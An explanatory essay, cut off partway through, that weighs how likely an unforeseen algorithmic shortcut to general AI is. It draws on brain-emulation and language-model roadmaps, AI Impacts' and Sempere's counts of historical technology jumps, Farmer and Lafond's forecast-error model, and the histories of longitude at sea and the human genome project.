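# How likely is an unexpected algorithmic shortcut to general AI?

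## What would count as a shortcut to general AI?

General AI is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all the intellectual work of skilled humans. People who forecast its arrival usually pick a method, estimate how much of some input the method needs, and work out when that much will be available. An early example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which used estimates of the human brain's processing power to work out when computer hardware would match it, and argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. Such a date applies only to the chosen method. Another method might need far less of the input and produce general AI earlier, and the forecast gives no evidence about how likely that is.

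A *known route* to general AI is a method that informed people expect to work without a new fundamental idea, given enough of some input such as computing power, data or brain scans. A *roadmap* is a stated plan for a known route, with its steps, inputs and expected dates. A *shortcut* is a technique absent from the roadmap that reaches general AI much sooner or at a small fraction of the cost. The question is how likely such a technique is to reach general AI before the roadmap would have.

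Writers set different bars for general AI. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2050 machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. That is a lower bar than doing all kinds of skilled work. His book *Superintelligence* concerns a higher bar, which *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* describes as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

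The words "would have" should refer to the dates given in the roadmap, even if following it would take longer or never work. Suppose that language models never reach general AI, however large they get, and that in 2070 somebody reaches it with a new *paradigm* (a family of methods that share a basic design and way of training). The new paradigm would technically be faster than a route that never gets there, but hardly anyone would call it a shortcut, since it came decades after the date on the roadmap, and came because the roadmap had failed. A critic who thinks language models are a dead end is therefore not necessarily predicting a shortcut. The critic is predicting that general AI will require a new idea, which could easily take longer to find than the roadmap allowed for reaching general AI.

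Steady gains in efficiency don't count either, because a sensible roadmap already allows for them. Large gains are harder to classify. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), recalls an estimate that the Wellcome Trust published in 2023 for mapping the wiring of a mouse brain: $200–300 million for imaging, another $7–21 billion for human proofreaders, and up to 17 years of work. He now thinks that about five years and $100 million might be enough (later in the essay, he says the low hundreds of millions), thanks to a way of swelling brain tissue so that light microscopes can image it, protein "barcodes" that give each neuron its own colour, and neuron-tracing software from Google. Both figures are estimates for a job nobody has finished, but the estimated cost has fallen more than tenfold on any reading. This comes close to being a shortcut to a map of a mouse brain, but it only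 makes one step of one route to general AI cheaper, without changing the plan.

How much sooner counts as "markedly" sooner is a choice. One option is the threshold used by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The group calls a single advance a *discontinuity* if it is worth at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

Finally, general AI might come years early by the expected method if a government multiplied the budget for a known approach by ten, or if AI systems took over much of the research on it. For some purposes that would matter just as much as a shortcut, but it is a different event, and the history of surprising inventions is poor evidence about it.

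### Whole brain emulation

Two routes have been serious candidates for a known path to general AI. The older is whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain into software in enough detail that the software behaves as the brain would. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) wrote a roadmap for it, *Whole Brain Emulation*. They thought that the goal was well defined and apparently reachable with extrapolations of the technology of the time, while artificial intelligence had no clear measure of how far away success was.

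Brain emulation is appealing largely because its builders don't need to understand intelligence. They need a database of the brain's parts and the local rules for how those parts change from moment to moment. If both are right, the emulation should reproduce thought along with everything else the brain does.

Technicians first scan a dead brain by fixing it chemically, cutting it into very thin slices and imaging each one. The workshop's consensus called for a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres are only about 50 nanometres across. Software then has to correct distortions in the images, trace each cell from slice to slice, find the synapses (the junctions where neurons signal to each other), classify the cells, and estimate the values that govern how each part behaves. Finally, a computer simulates the resulting model, with a body and surroundings for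 it to act in. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed to try this on a worm or an insect, then on mice and larger mammals, and only then on a human. They aimed to reproduce the full range of human behaviour and learning. They set aside the further test of whether an emulation could hold down a human job, the test closest to general AI as defined above.

The dates depend on how much detail the simulation needs, because detail costs *compute*, the amount of calculation a job uses. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as one multiplication. FLOPS, with a capital S, is a speed: operations per second. In 2008 the Roadrunner supercomputer at Los Alamos reached 1.7 × 10^15 FLOPS, so a full day on it comes to about 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP. Sandberg and Bostrom calculated when a computer costing $1 million could run a human brain at each level of detail, if hardware went on improving at the old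 rate. Most of those at the workshop expected the right level to be one of these:

| What the simulation tracks | Speed needed (FLOPS) | Earliest year, supercomputer trend | Earliest year, ordinary-computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons that fire, and their connections | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Also currents and voltages within each neuron | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Also concentrations of chemicals | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |

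For a project with a $1 billion computer budget, they estimated dates a further 11 years earlier on the supercomputer trend and 19 years earlier on the other. Their rough conclusion was that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if the middle level is enough.

These dates are for hardware, and they assume that the scans and neuron models will be ready in time. Sandberg and Bostrom considered the tasks that only emulation needs, such as handling huge numbers of tissue blocks and reading a neuron's settings off an image, the hardest to forecast, because few people worked on them and there was little funding. They also assumed that there is some level of detail below which the particulars stop mattering, and said that emulation is infeasible without one. So even this route counted as known only if those assumptions held.

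The hardware now more or less exists. Schons reports that in 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of natural speed. Such a machine costs vastly more than $1 million, so the table's date of 2019 was far too early. The ordinary-computer column is closer, since its date of 2042 becomes 2023 after subtracting 19 years for a billion-dollar budget. But the simulation was not a copy of any person's brain, because the team guessed the wiring from a scan far too coarse to show single cells and gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth of the connections it should have had.

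Brain emulation still lacks the data it needs. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, reviewed progress since the roadmap across five species. Progress on wiring maps has been mostly good. The cost per reconstructed neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, and complete maps of the adult fruit fly brain now exist. In mice, the largest densely mapped piece is one cubic millimetre of cortex. The largest human piece is about the same size, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Recording of live activity is further behind. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once at single-cell resolution. Even in the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, the best recordings capture about half. Models of the worm and the fly reproduce some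 behaviours, such as feeding and grooming in the fly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation.

Schons, who led that project, gives figures that he calls optimistic. They put a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions, provided that somebody first emulates a brain of under a million neurons. He adds that the human date could easily slip by 20 to 50 years. The central estimate for human emulation has barely moved in the eighteen years since the roadmap. The researcher known as davidad is more hopeful. In *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, a written debate that included Sandberg, he defends a plan that he thinks might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. He thinks the step most likely to fail is labelling proteins in nerve-cell membranes.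 If he is right, his plan would speed up work on a known route, which would not count as a shortcut.

The answer also depends on who counts as informed. When Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, whole brain emulation got 46% among participants at conferences on general AI and 0% among the hundred most cited AI researchers, according to the *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* notes.

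Bostrom doubted that emulation would arrive first. In his article for The Conversation, he wrote that it needs no deep theoretical breakthrough, but that the technology would probably produce a crude, distorted, human-like mind before a faithful copy. Even earlier, he expected the work to lead to *neuromorphic AI*, which borrows principles from the brain without copying it realistically. Emulation research produces scans, parts lists and working models of small circuits. An engineer might work out from them how some piece of cortex learns, then use that principle without most of the scan. Sandberg and Bostrom had listed AI among the uses for partial results.

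On the definitions above this would be a shortcut, though an odd one, because work on the roadmap would have made it possible. Progress along a known route would then raise the chance that another approach reaches general AI first. Daniel Eth, a physicist at Yale who compared AI built from scratch, brain-inspired AI and emulation in 2017, reports Bostrom's view that brain-inspired AI is the least safe of the three. In his own article, Bostrom objects that it could succeed while its builders only partly understood it.

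There is little sign so far of a spill-over from brain mapping to AI. Language models are networks of simple units with adjustable connections, an idea loosely based on neurons. But researchers were already modelling the mind with such networks in the 1980s, long before anyone had mapped a fly's brain. Schons likens language models to aeroplanes, which fly without a bird's feathers or muscles.

### Scaling up language models

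Whether something counts as a shortcut depends on which roadmap it is compared with and when that roadmap was written. If language models reach general AI before mid-century, a reader of Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for brain emulation could fairly call them a shortcut, although Sandberg and Bostrom did mention that AI might overtake emulation. Most forecasters in 2026 see language models as the known route.

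A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, nearly always arranged in a design called the transformer. In training, the program predicts the next word or word fragment in a stretch of text, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the parameters to make the correct answer slightly more likely. This process repeats trillions of times. Developers then train the model further on conversations and on problems whose answers a computer can check. *Scaling* means using more parameters and training data, which requires more compute, or letting the finished model use more compute on each question.

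Supporters think the path to general AI is already laid out because a model's error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as compute rises. Developers can fit the curve to small training runs and forecast the result of a much larger one before they pay for it. Models with lower error have also tended to be competent at more kinds of task. Companies can buy the main inputs, which are chips, electricity, data, and people to write or check examples. If all this continues, reaching general AI will mostly take construction and money.

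The curve's weakness is that it forecasts errors in predicting text but doesn't show where general AI would be reached. Supporters have to judge separately how low the error must go, or which tests would show that the goal is near. Emulation has the opposite problem, because people could recognise the endpoint, a program that behaves like a person, but nobody can yet obtain the input.

Better methods also contribute to progress through scaling, and forecasters measure them by *algorithmic efficiency*, the factor by which they cut the compute needed for a fixed level of performance. If last year's method took 10^24 FLOP to reach some test score and this year's takes a quarter of that, efficiency has risen by a factor of 4. *Effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by this factor, so a developer who also has three times as many chips has 12 times as much effective compute. A roadmap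 for scaling normally includes a steady yearly gain of this kind. A shortcut might look like a sudden gain of a factor of a thousand, and the usual evidence that such gains are possible is the human brain, which runs on very little power.

A shortcut is more likely to appear over a longer period. The *hazard rate* is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. At a hazard rate of 2%, the chance of a shortcut is about 10% over a five-year roadmap and more than 50% over a forty-year one. The same hazard rate is therefore a much bigger threat to the emulation plan of 2008 than to a plan that expects general AI within a few years. To estimate the rate, forecasters choose a *reference class*, the past cases they compare with the new one, and find the *base rate*, how often the event happened in those cases.

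### Why it matters whether general AI comes as a surprise

Katja Grace of AI Impacts gave the main practical reason for asking this question. In AXRP's *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021), a podcast interview, she describes the group's work as researching high-level questions about the future of AI and making what is known accessible. Her argument starts from the fact that some things are worth doing before human-level AI exists. If its approach will be obvious for years, many people will see it coming, and somebody will probably do the most urgent things then. Anyone who tries to do them early risks duplicating that work, or failing because it is hard to see so far ahead what needs doing. She argues that early effort should, in that case, go to whatever takes a long time, such as better institutions, a change in the direction of research, technical work that more people could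 not speed up, and ways of getting clearer warning.

If human-level AI instead arrives with little notice, the only people who prepare will be the few who already expect it. Unlike in the case with more warning, they should go straight to the most important jobs, such as building tools to control moderately powerful systems.

Grace did not claim that the case was conclusive, and part of it is out of date. She was writing for a small group who expected human-level AI when others did not, and many more people expect it now. But most of them expect it to arrive by one route, and some of their preparations would work only for that route. For instance, a rule that applies only to developers who use more than a fixed amount of training compute would not cover a method that needed a thousandth as much.

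General AI could also arrive suddenly by a known route. One commenter on the *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* notes compared emulation to picking the lock on somebody else's store of advanced technology, where years of better lock-picking tools deliver nothing until the door opens and everything behind it becomes available at once. A shortcut could even give years of warning if its early versions were weak and public. Still, a technique that nobody has planned for is the most obvious way for general AI to arrive unexpectedly.

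Grace suggested that less than a person-year of work might substantially clarify several of the underlying questions, including how well practitioners foresee developments in their own fields, how much of AI's progress comes from ideas and how much from hardware, and how often comparable technologies have jumped ahead of their trend. She had already started on the last question, and her very preliminary finding was that such jumps are rare.

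## How often has a technology jumped far ahead of its trend?

Grace initially thought jumps were rare, based on a few checked cases. After AI Impacts finished expanding the study, she wrote in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) that jumps were more common than she had previously thought, though "still not that common". What we can infer about shortcuts from the count depends on how the researchers found the jumps and what caused them.

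### How AI Impacts measured jumps

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes a deliberate search for technologies that might have leapt ahead of their trends. The researchers collected around ninety suggestions from questions on Facebook and Quora, a bounty for readers, and image searches for abrupt graphs. Where they could find data, they chose one or more measures of progress, such as the weight of cotton a person could clean in a day. They ended up with 37 trends (38 by another of their counts) in about 21 areas, from the size of ships to deaths from syphilis.

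To measure a jump, AI Impacts takes the trend before it, usually a straight line or steady percentage growth, and calculates how many years the old rate would have needed to reach the new point. It then subtracts the years that actually passed. *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* provides a simple example. A superconductor is a material that loses all electrical resistance when it is cold enough, and the paper tracks the highest temperature at which any known material does so. In 1986 the record was 35 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) and had been rising by about 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987 a ceramic called YBa2Cu3O7 reached 93 kelvin. At the old rate, that gain of 58 kelvin would have taken about 141 years instead of one, so the jump was worth about 140 years of progress.

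AI Impacts calls a jump large if it puts a technology at least 100 years ahead of its trend, and moderate if it puts it 10 to 100 years ahead. It calls a jump *robust* if a researcher judged that it clearly broke with an established trend, because a point far from a noisy or sparse trend is not very surprising. Ten events caused large robust jumps and another five caused moderate robust ones. A further 48 events caused jumps at least ten years ahead of the best guess of the trend, but those trends were too unclear for the jumps to be remarkable.

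The table lists the ten, with sizes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last updated substantially in 2020. The grouping by cause is rough and based on Grace's descriptions.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Sheer size |
| *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | About 400 | Sheer size |
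| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | New technique |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Renewed investment |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Sheer size |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 | New technique |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge span | Over 100 | Sheer size, helped by a new design theory |
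| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | About 7,000 | New technique and huge investment |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | New technique |
| YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Superconducting temperature | 140 | New technique |

The jumps in size made by the *Great Eastern* and the Paris Gun are little evidence about shortcuts, because in both cases someone chose to push one measure very far at the expense of others. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a ship that large would be good, and it ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun shelled Paris from 75 miles away, but with a small payload and poor accuracy. Grace suggests that such a shot may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth making.

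The second telegraph cable used the same technique as the first, which had worked for only about a month. Most of the eight-year gap between them was due to a lack of support, and Cyrus West Field, a persistent businessman, raised much of the money. Nuclear weapons are harder to classify because they required both a newly discovered physical process and a project that cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

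That leaves five jumps that owed much to a new technique, and informed people could have predicted three of them. Telegraphs already worked on land when the first Atlantic cable was laid. Aeroplanes had been getting faster every year but couldn't cross the ocean until their range reached about 1,600 miles, so the speed of ocean crossings rose by years of improvement at once. A newspaper had already offered a prize for the first crossing. Missiles followed the same pattern, and Grace notes that somebody watching rocket speeds could plausibly have predicted the jump.

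The remaining two, high-temperature superconductors and nuclear weapons, look more like shortcuts. Physicists had understood the leading theory of superconductivity to rule it out above about 30 kelvin. By the time they realised that nuclear weapons were possible, a huge effort to build them was already well worthwhile. But neither case fits exactly. As far as AI Impacts could tell, nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same amount of destruction. The superconductors set a temperature record, which is not the same as doing an existing job at a small fraction of the cost.

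A new technique can also transform a field without any jump. AI Impacts found that the number of books produced in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years afterwards. Grace counted 15 of the 38 trends as having a fairly sharp change in the rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. She says that somebody should check this before relying on it. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect further fast progress to follow. A shortcut might also look unimpressive when it first appears but still lead to general AI early because it improves faster than the old method.

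### Why the frequency is a loose upper bound

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) contained at least one large robust jump. The average rate was about 0.1% per trend per year, or one such jump per trend every thousand years. Applying that rate unchanged to a forty-year roadmap would give about a 4% chance of such a jump.

AI Impacts says the results may serve as "a loose upper bound" on how often similar trends jump, because the researchers picked trends they suspected had jumped. A random set of trends would presumably contain fewer jumps.

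Jumps large enough to matter may be more common than the figure of 0.1% suggests. The researchers followed some trends for only part of their history, so they may have missed jumps. The figure also counts only jumps of a century or more, while a gain of ten years would be enough to upset most forecasts of general AI. Including the moderate robust jumps raises the total from 14 to 20 (one event can cause jumps in several trends). Including every jump on an unclear trend raises it to 88, so the result depends heavily on which trends a researcher counts as clear. It also depends on the choice of curve. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead if ship sizes were growing by a steady percentage, but only 11 or 13 years ahead on the accelerating curve that naval ships seemed to follow.

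Jumps were also much more common in some kinds of measure than in others. AI Impacts separated features of a product, such as the size of a ship, from measures of roughly what the product is for, such as the amount of cotton cleaned. The 16 trends in product features had an average of 4.6 jumps each, and 11 of them had at least one jump of a century or more. The six trends that tracked a product's main purpose had two jumps in total, both of less than a century. Six trends is a small sample, but doing nearly all skilled intellectual work is much more like a main purpose than a feature, so the lower rate is probably the better guide.

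### Sempere's broader sample

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. After reading about each one, he thought 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have one and 18 probably didn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies.

He used a lower standard than AI Impacts did. He guessed that a third of his 12 would hold up under a more thorough investigation, which would leave about four technologies in 50 with a large and robust jump. He thought this reduction might be too harsh, since AI Impacts' test for robustness also excluded the fall in book prices after the printing press.

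To get a yearly rate, Sempere first averaged the time from the earliest mention of a technology to its first big jump. The average was 1,055 years, which implies a chance of about 0.1% a year, very close to AI Impacts' figure. But some of his technologies go back thousands of years, and all of his jumps except printing came after 1850. He therefore left out printing and counted from 1750, or from when the technology began if that was later. The average wait fell to 88 years, or a little over 1% a year. That rate applies only to technologies that eventually jump. Sempere thinks about one in ten has a large and robust jump, so the chance for a randomly chosen technology is again about 0.1% a year.

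The agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two-thirds discount is a guess, the 88 years come from just 11 cases, and the answer changes tenfold with the starting date. Sempere also suspected that his own interest in the subject led him to see too many jumps. A commenter from AI Impacts added that a heading as broad as robotics covers many technologies, so it could easily contain a jump even if jumps in any one technology are very rare. Sempere then checked and found big jumps in 24% of the broad headings and 24% of the narrow ones, although moderate jumps were more common in the broad ones.

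Another commenter thought the exercise nearly useless, arguing that a researcher with enough archives and hindsight can find some graph on which almost anything looks continuous. The commenter preferred to ask whether the change was abrupt for the people who had to respond to it. Sempere answered that he had not explained away discontinuities like this, and that if he had, 12 in 50 would be an underestimate. The objection is therefore a reason to expect more surprises than the graphs show. The commenter's test also fits the definition of a shortcut quite well, since that definition depends on what informed people expected.

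### Jumps that come from spending

The longest argument in the comments began when Sempere suggested that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, was perhaps a discontinuity. One commenter replied that its developers had noticed a regular relationship between scale and performance, spent more money to scale further, and found that the relationship held, so any jump was in spending. Sempere answered that GPT-3 had still arrived sooner than he expected. It had 175 billion parameters, while the largest earlier language model, released only months before, had 17 billion.

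Another commenter pointed out that spending had caused several of the jumps in AI Impacts' own study, and thought that the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in one of her forecasts, had mostly assumed there would be no sudden leap in spending, without looking at who might attempt one. The first commenter accepted both points but thought so large a leap infeasible, and wanted to separate the two kinds of jump because a forecaster can check budgets in advance. The first commenter estimated that a secret American effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost about $1 trillion, when leading AI projects cost about $100 million. Given how fast compute in large AI projects had been growing, that ten-thousandfold increase would amount to slightly under four years of progress, too little to count as a discontinuity.

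The commenter who wanted to separate the two kinds of jump has the better case. The historical count should exclude jumps caused by extra spending, since spending only speeds up progress along a known route. Excluding them lowers the base rate for shortcuts, and probably lowers both Sempere's count and AI Impacts'. For instance, Sempere counted radar as a jump largely because massive state funding in the Second World War produced one improved version after another.

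### Does general AI deserve a higher rate?

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) argues that present evidence doesn't justify assigning general AI a higher chance of a sudden jump than other technologies. It starts from the low rate of such jumps across technologies in general, then examines eleven proposed reasons why the rate might be higher for general AI. AI Impacts finds none of them compelling, though it treats the question as open.

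The proposal closest to a shortcut is that intelligence depends on one simple algorithm, so whoever found it would make enormous progress in a single step. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things and jumps are still rare, so simplicity alone can't make them likely. It would change its mind given strong reason to think that intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions, and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps. I find the reply only partly convincing, because nobody has sorted past inventions by simplicity and counted the jumps. The nearest thing to a test is Grace's remark that the eight trends related to basic physics were not especially prone to jumps.

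Human evolution is a second argument that a modest change in design might produce a sudden leap in ability, since people are vastly more successful than other apes in some ways despite being closely related to them. AI Impacts answers that evolution wasn't selecting for the things people are now good at, such as science. Engineers aiming directly at those abilities might first have built something with a chimp-sized brain that was somewhat worse at them than a human. Much of the human advantage may also come from language and shared inventions, in which case comparing individual brains is misleading.

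Other proposals concern thresholds. For example, a steadily improving boat suddenly becomes much more useful when it can reach the next island. AI Impacts responds that people will spend more to reach a valuable threshold, until the expense offsets most of the gain. If so, technical performance may jump while value for money rises smoothly, as may have happened with nuclear weapons. I think this argument is good for goals that everybody can see but weaker for shortcuts, because investors can't bid up the cost of an idea they don't know exists.

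AI Impacts also argues that the ease of copying software would amplify an existing jump but not create one. Developers could soon run many copies of the first general AI, but these would normally replace large numbers of slightly worse systems. It similarly sees little reason to expect a jump from AI speeding up AI research, because feedback loops are common and very few grow strong enough to dominate.

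Nobody has made a decisive case for a higher rate, but that doesn't mean the rate is as low as the page claims. The page calls the base rate "extremely low" based on around five verified jumps of more than ten years, while the finished study has 20 robust ones.

### Technology costs as a random walk

Economists have approached the same problem by measuring ordinary forecast errors. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) models the cost of a technology as a *random walk with drift*. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies by making forecasts from past dates. For each forecast, they estimated the drift from the five yearly changes before that date and predicted costs up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts to compare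 with actual costs.

Three quantities determine the size of the error. Write τ for the number of years ahead, m for the number of past yearly changes behind the estimate, and K for the volatility, which is the standard deviation of the yearly change in the natural logarithm of cost. If each year's shock is independent of the last, the forecast error has a variance of

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term is there because shocks pile up, and the second because the forecaster has only m years from which to estimate the drift. In practice a shock in one year tends to carry over into the next. With θ for the strength of this carry-over, the variance becomes

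K² × A / (1 + θ²), where A = −2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)

Farmer and Lafond found that θ = 0.63 matches the errors well.

Solar panels have a volatility of 0.15 and a record of 33 yearly changes. For a forecast five years ahead, A is about 13.8. Dividing by 1 + θ², which is 1.40, gives 9.9, and multiplying by 0.15² gives a variance of 0.22. The standard deviation is therefore 0.47, so a typical error is a factor of about 1.6. If the cost were ten times lower than the forecast, the error would be 2.30 (the natural logarithm of ten), or 4.9 standard deviations. Farmer and Lafond use Student's t-distribution to account for K being an estimate, which makes the chance of a cost at least that far below the forecast about 1 in 70,000.

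The same sum for other technologies, using each one's full record, gives very different answers:

| Technology | Average yearly fall in cost | Volatility (K) | Chance of a cost ten times below forecast after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 10% | 0.15 | 1 in 70,000 |
| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | 1 in 500 |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 36% | 0.38 | 1 in 33 |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 0.83 | 1 in 5 |

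Across all 53 technologies, the ones that improve faster are also more volatile. A tenfold surprise is extremely unlikely for most of them, mainly chemicals less volatile than solar panels, but it would be unremarkable for DNA sequencing. At their average rates of improvement, solar panels take about 23 years to improve tenfold and DNA sequencing takes less than three, so a surprise of that size would put sequencing ahead of its trend by much less time. If AI methods behave like other fast-moving technologies, a tenfold surprise in cost could be fairly common without moving the date of general AI by very much.

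Choosing a different curve doesn't easily remove these errors. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on time with forecasts based on total production to date. The second method does only slightly better, and the two usually miss in the same direction by a similar amount.

I wouldn't put much weight on the smallest probabilities. Farmer and Lafond found little evidence that extreme errors are more common than their model implies, but a few thousand overlapping forecasts can't confirm odds of 1 in 70,000. The model also disagrees sharply with the AI Impacts record. Under the model, a hundred-year jump in solar panel costs is practically impossible, while a rate of 0.1% a year gives about a 1 in 200 chance over five years.

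Some of that gap arises because AI Impacts chose cases it suspected of containing jumps. The rest probably comes from what each study measures. One enormous ship can set a record, but the average cost of a chemical falls only when its manufacturers produce it more cheaply. Cost data also tend to cover one kind of product, so they may omit a different technology that does the same job. Farmer and Lafond can estimate the chance that one technology will undercut another. In their example, solar panels start at three times the price of a rival whose cost stays flat on average, and have an even chance of being cheaper after about 11 years. The calculation needs a price history for both technologies, so it can't be applied to a technique that nobody has invented yet.

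## When a field had a confident roadmap, did something else get there first?

The histories of whole projects also provide evidence, because they show what people in a field planned, what they thought of the alternatives at the time, and which method reached the goal. In three of the six cases here (longitude at sea, the human genome and protein shapes), a rival to the main plan reached the goal first or at about the same time. In the other three (computer chips, solar panels and chess), the planned method won.

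### Longitude at sea

A navigator who knows the local time and the time at Greenwich can work out how far east or west the ship is, because the Earth turns 15 degrees an hour. If noon on board comes six hours after noon at Greenwich, the ship is at 90 degrees west. Local time is easy to find from the Sun, but the time at Greenwich was hard to know after weeks at sea. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a practical solution.

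Astronomers planned to use the Moon as a clock. It moves against the stars by about its own width every hour, so a navigator could measure the angle between the Moon and a star and look up when that angle would occur at Greenwich. This method of *lunar distances* required exact star positions, good predictions of the Moon's motion and an instrument that worked on a moving deck. The plan had no target date, but able people spent their careers on it. James Bradley, the third Astronomer Royal, worked for decades on better star positions, according to the Linda Hall Library.

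The alternative was to carry Greenwich time on board in a clock. The idea dated from the sixteenth century, but Isaac Newton and others doubted that any clock could keep accurate time despite a ship's motion and changes of temperature. John Harrison, an instrument-maker, spent decades proving that one could. His main backer was the Board of Longitude, the official body that judged the prize and also supported the astronomers.

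Both methods of finding longitude started to work at almost the same time. The blog essay *Two books about longitude* dates the sea trial of Harrison's fourth timekeeper, a large watch, to 1761. History of Information reports that in the same year the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne got good results with Tobias Mayer's lunar tables on a voyage to St Helena. According to Royal Museums Greenwich, using those tables took three to four hours of calculation. From 1767, much of that calculation came already done in Maskelyne's *Nautical Almanac*.

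Harrison's watch therefore came about six years before the more convenient version of the lunar method, but few ships benefited. Royal Museums Greenwich notes that timekeepers had to become far cheaper than Harrison's before they were much use to most navigators. They were affordable and common only by the mid-nineteenth century, according to *A not so brief history of lunar distances* (2020). Voyages of exploration used each method to check the other, and people considered the astronomical results more certain than those from timekeepers alone, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Navigating from Captain Cook to GPS*. The chronometer eventually won out, but it probably didn't give ordinary ships a way to find longitude any sooner than the lunar method did.

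### The human genome

The Human Genome Project had a much more definite plan. Governments and charities launched it in 1990 to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA by 2005, at a cost usually given as $3 billion. No machine could read a whole chromosome from end to end, so researchers had to read short stretches and join the ones that overlapped. *Beyond the Human Genome Project* compares this to a jigsaw puzzle. The worst problem is repeats, stretches of nearly identical DNA that occur in many places, like pieces of blue sky that seem to fit anywhere.

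The public laboratories used a *clone-by-clone* method. They copied large pieces of DNA, typically 40,000 to 400,000 letters long, in bacteria, and worked out where each piece belonged on its chromosome. They then broke each piece into fragments, read them, and reassembled them separately from the other pieces. This left fewer fragments to fit together at a time, and repeats elsewhere in the genome couldn't cause errors.

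Weber and Myers (1997), in *Human Whole-Genome Shotgun Sequencing*, proposed breaking up the entire genome at once and reassembling the sequence by computer. The method relied mainly on reading both ends of each fragment. A program could use the known distance between two reads, about 10,000 letters, to place them on either side of a repeat without first assembling the repeat. They estimated that the clone-by-clone method would cost $130 million a year for seven years and finish at the end of 2003. The same yearly budget would pay for enough shotgun data to cover the genome ten times over in three years, with $90 million left for software. Filling the remaining gaps would cost extra.

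Green (1997), in *Against a Whole-Genome Shotgun*, replied in the same issue of the journal. He accepted that it was not too late to change methods, but said that any replacement had to be as likely to succeed as the existing plan and offer a significant advantage. He thought the shotgun method met neither condition. Repeats, he argued, would make assembly far harder at the scale of a whole genome, and success with bacteria was no guide because bacteria have very few repeats. He also warned that nobody would discover a failure until late in the project, when there would be no time to start again. He expected the method to cost more, quite possibly twice as much. Weber and Myers asked the US National Institutes of Health to fund a pilot project, but the established researchers rejected the idea.

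Perkin-Elmer, a maker of laboratory instruments, then paid for it. In May 1998 the company announced a new business with the geneticist Craig Venter that would substantially complete the genome in three years (Perkin-Elmer, 1998). The business, later named Celera, would use Perkin-Elmer's new sequencing machines and expected to have more capacity than the rest of the world combined. The public project had by then sequenced about 3% of the genome. CBS News reported that the partners put their cost at perhaps $200 million, against $3 billion for the public project. *The Human Genome Project Aims for 2003* (Goodman, 1998) warned that any comparison had to allow for the public money spent on other species, new technology, training and ethics. Celera's speed also came from better machines and a large budget as well as a different method, so only part of the gain counts as a shortcut.

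Scientists on the public project first insisted that Celera was no real challenge. The Scientist's *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003* describes how the project's leaders then set a deadline for a "working draft" that roughly matched Celera's. *New goals for the U.S. Human Genome Project* (1998) promised the draft by the end of 2001 and the full sequence by the end of 2003, two years early. People disagreed about how much of this was due to Celera. Francis Collins, who led the US effort, told Goodman that the private plans had a "crystallizing effect", but that the public centres were already able to go faster. *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of the project's data-sharing rules, reports that two other leaders, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, had expected to finish before 2005 with only incremental improvements.

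The two sides announced their results together at the White House on 26 June 2000 and published them in February 2001. *The sequence of the human genome* (2001) reports that Celera collected its reads in nine months, but they covered the genome only about five times. Celera made up some of the shortfall with public data, which it cut into artificial reads.

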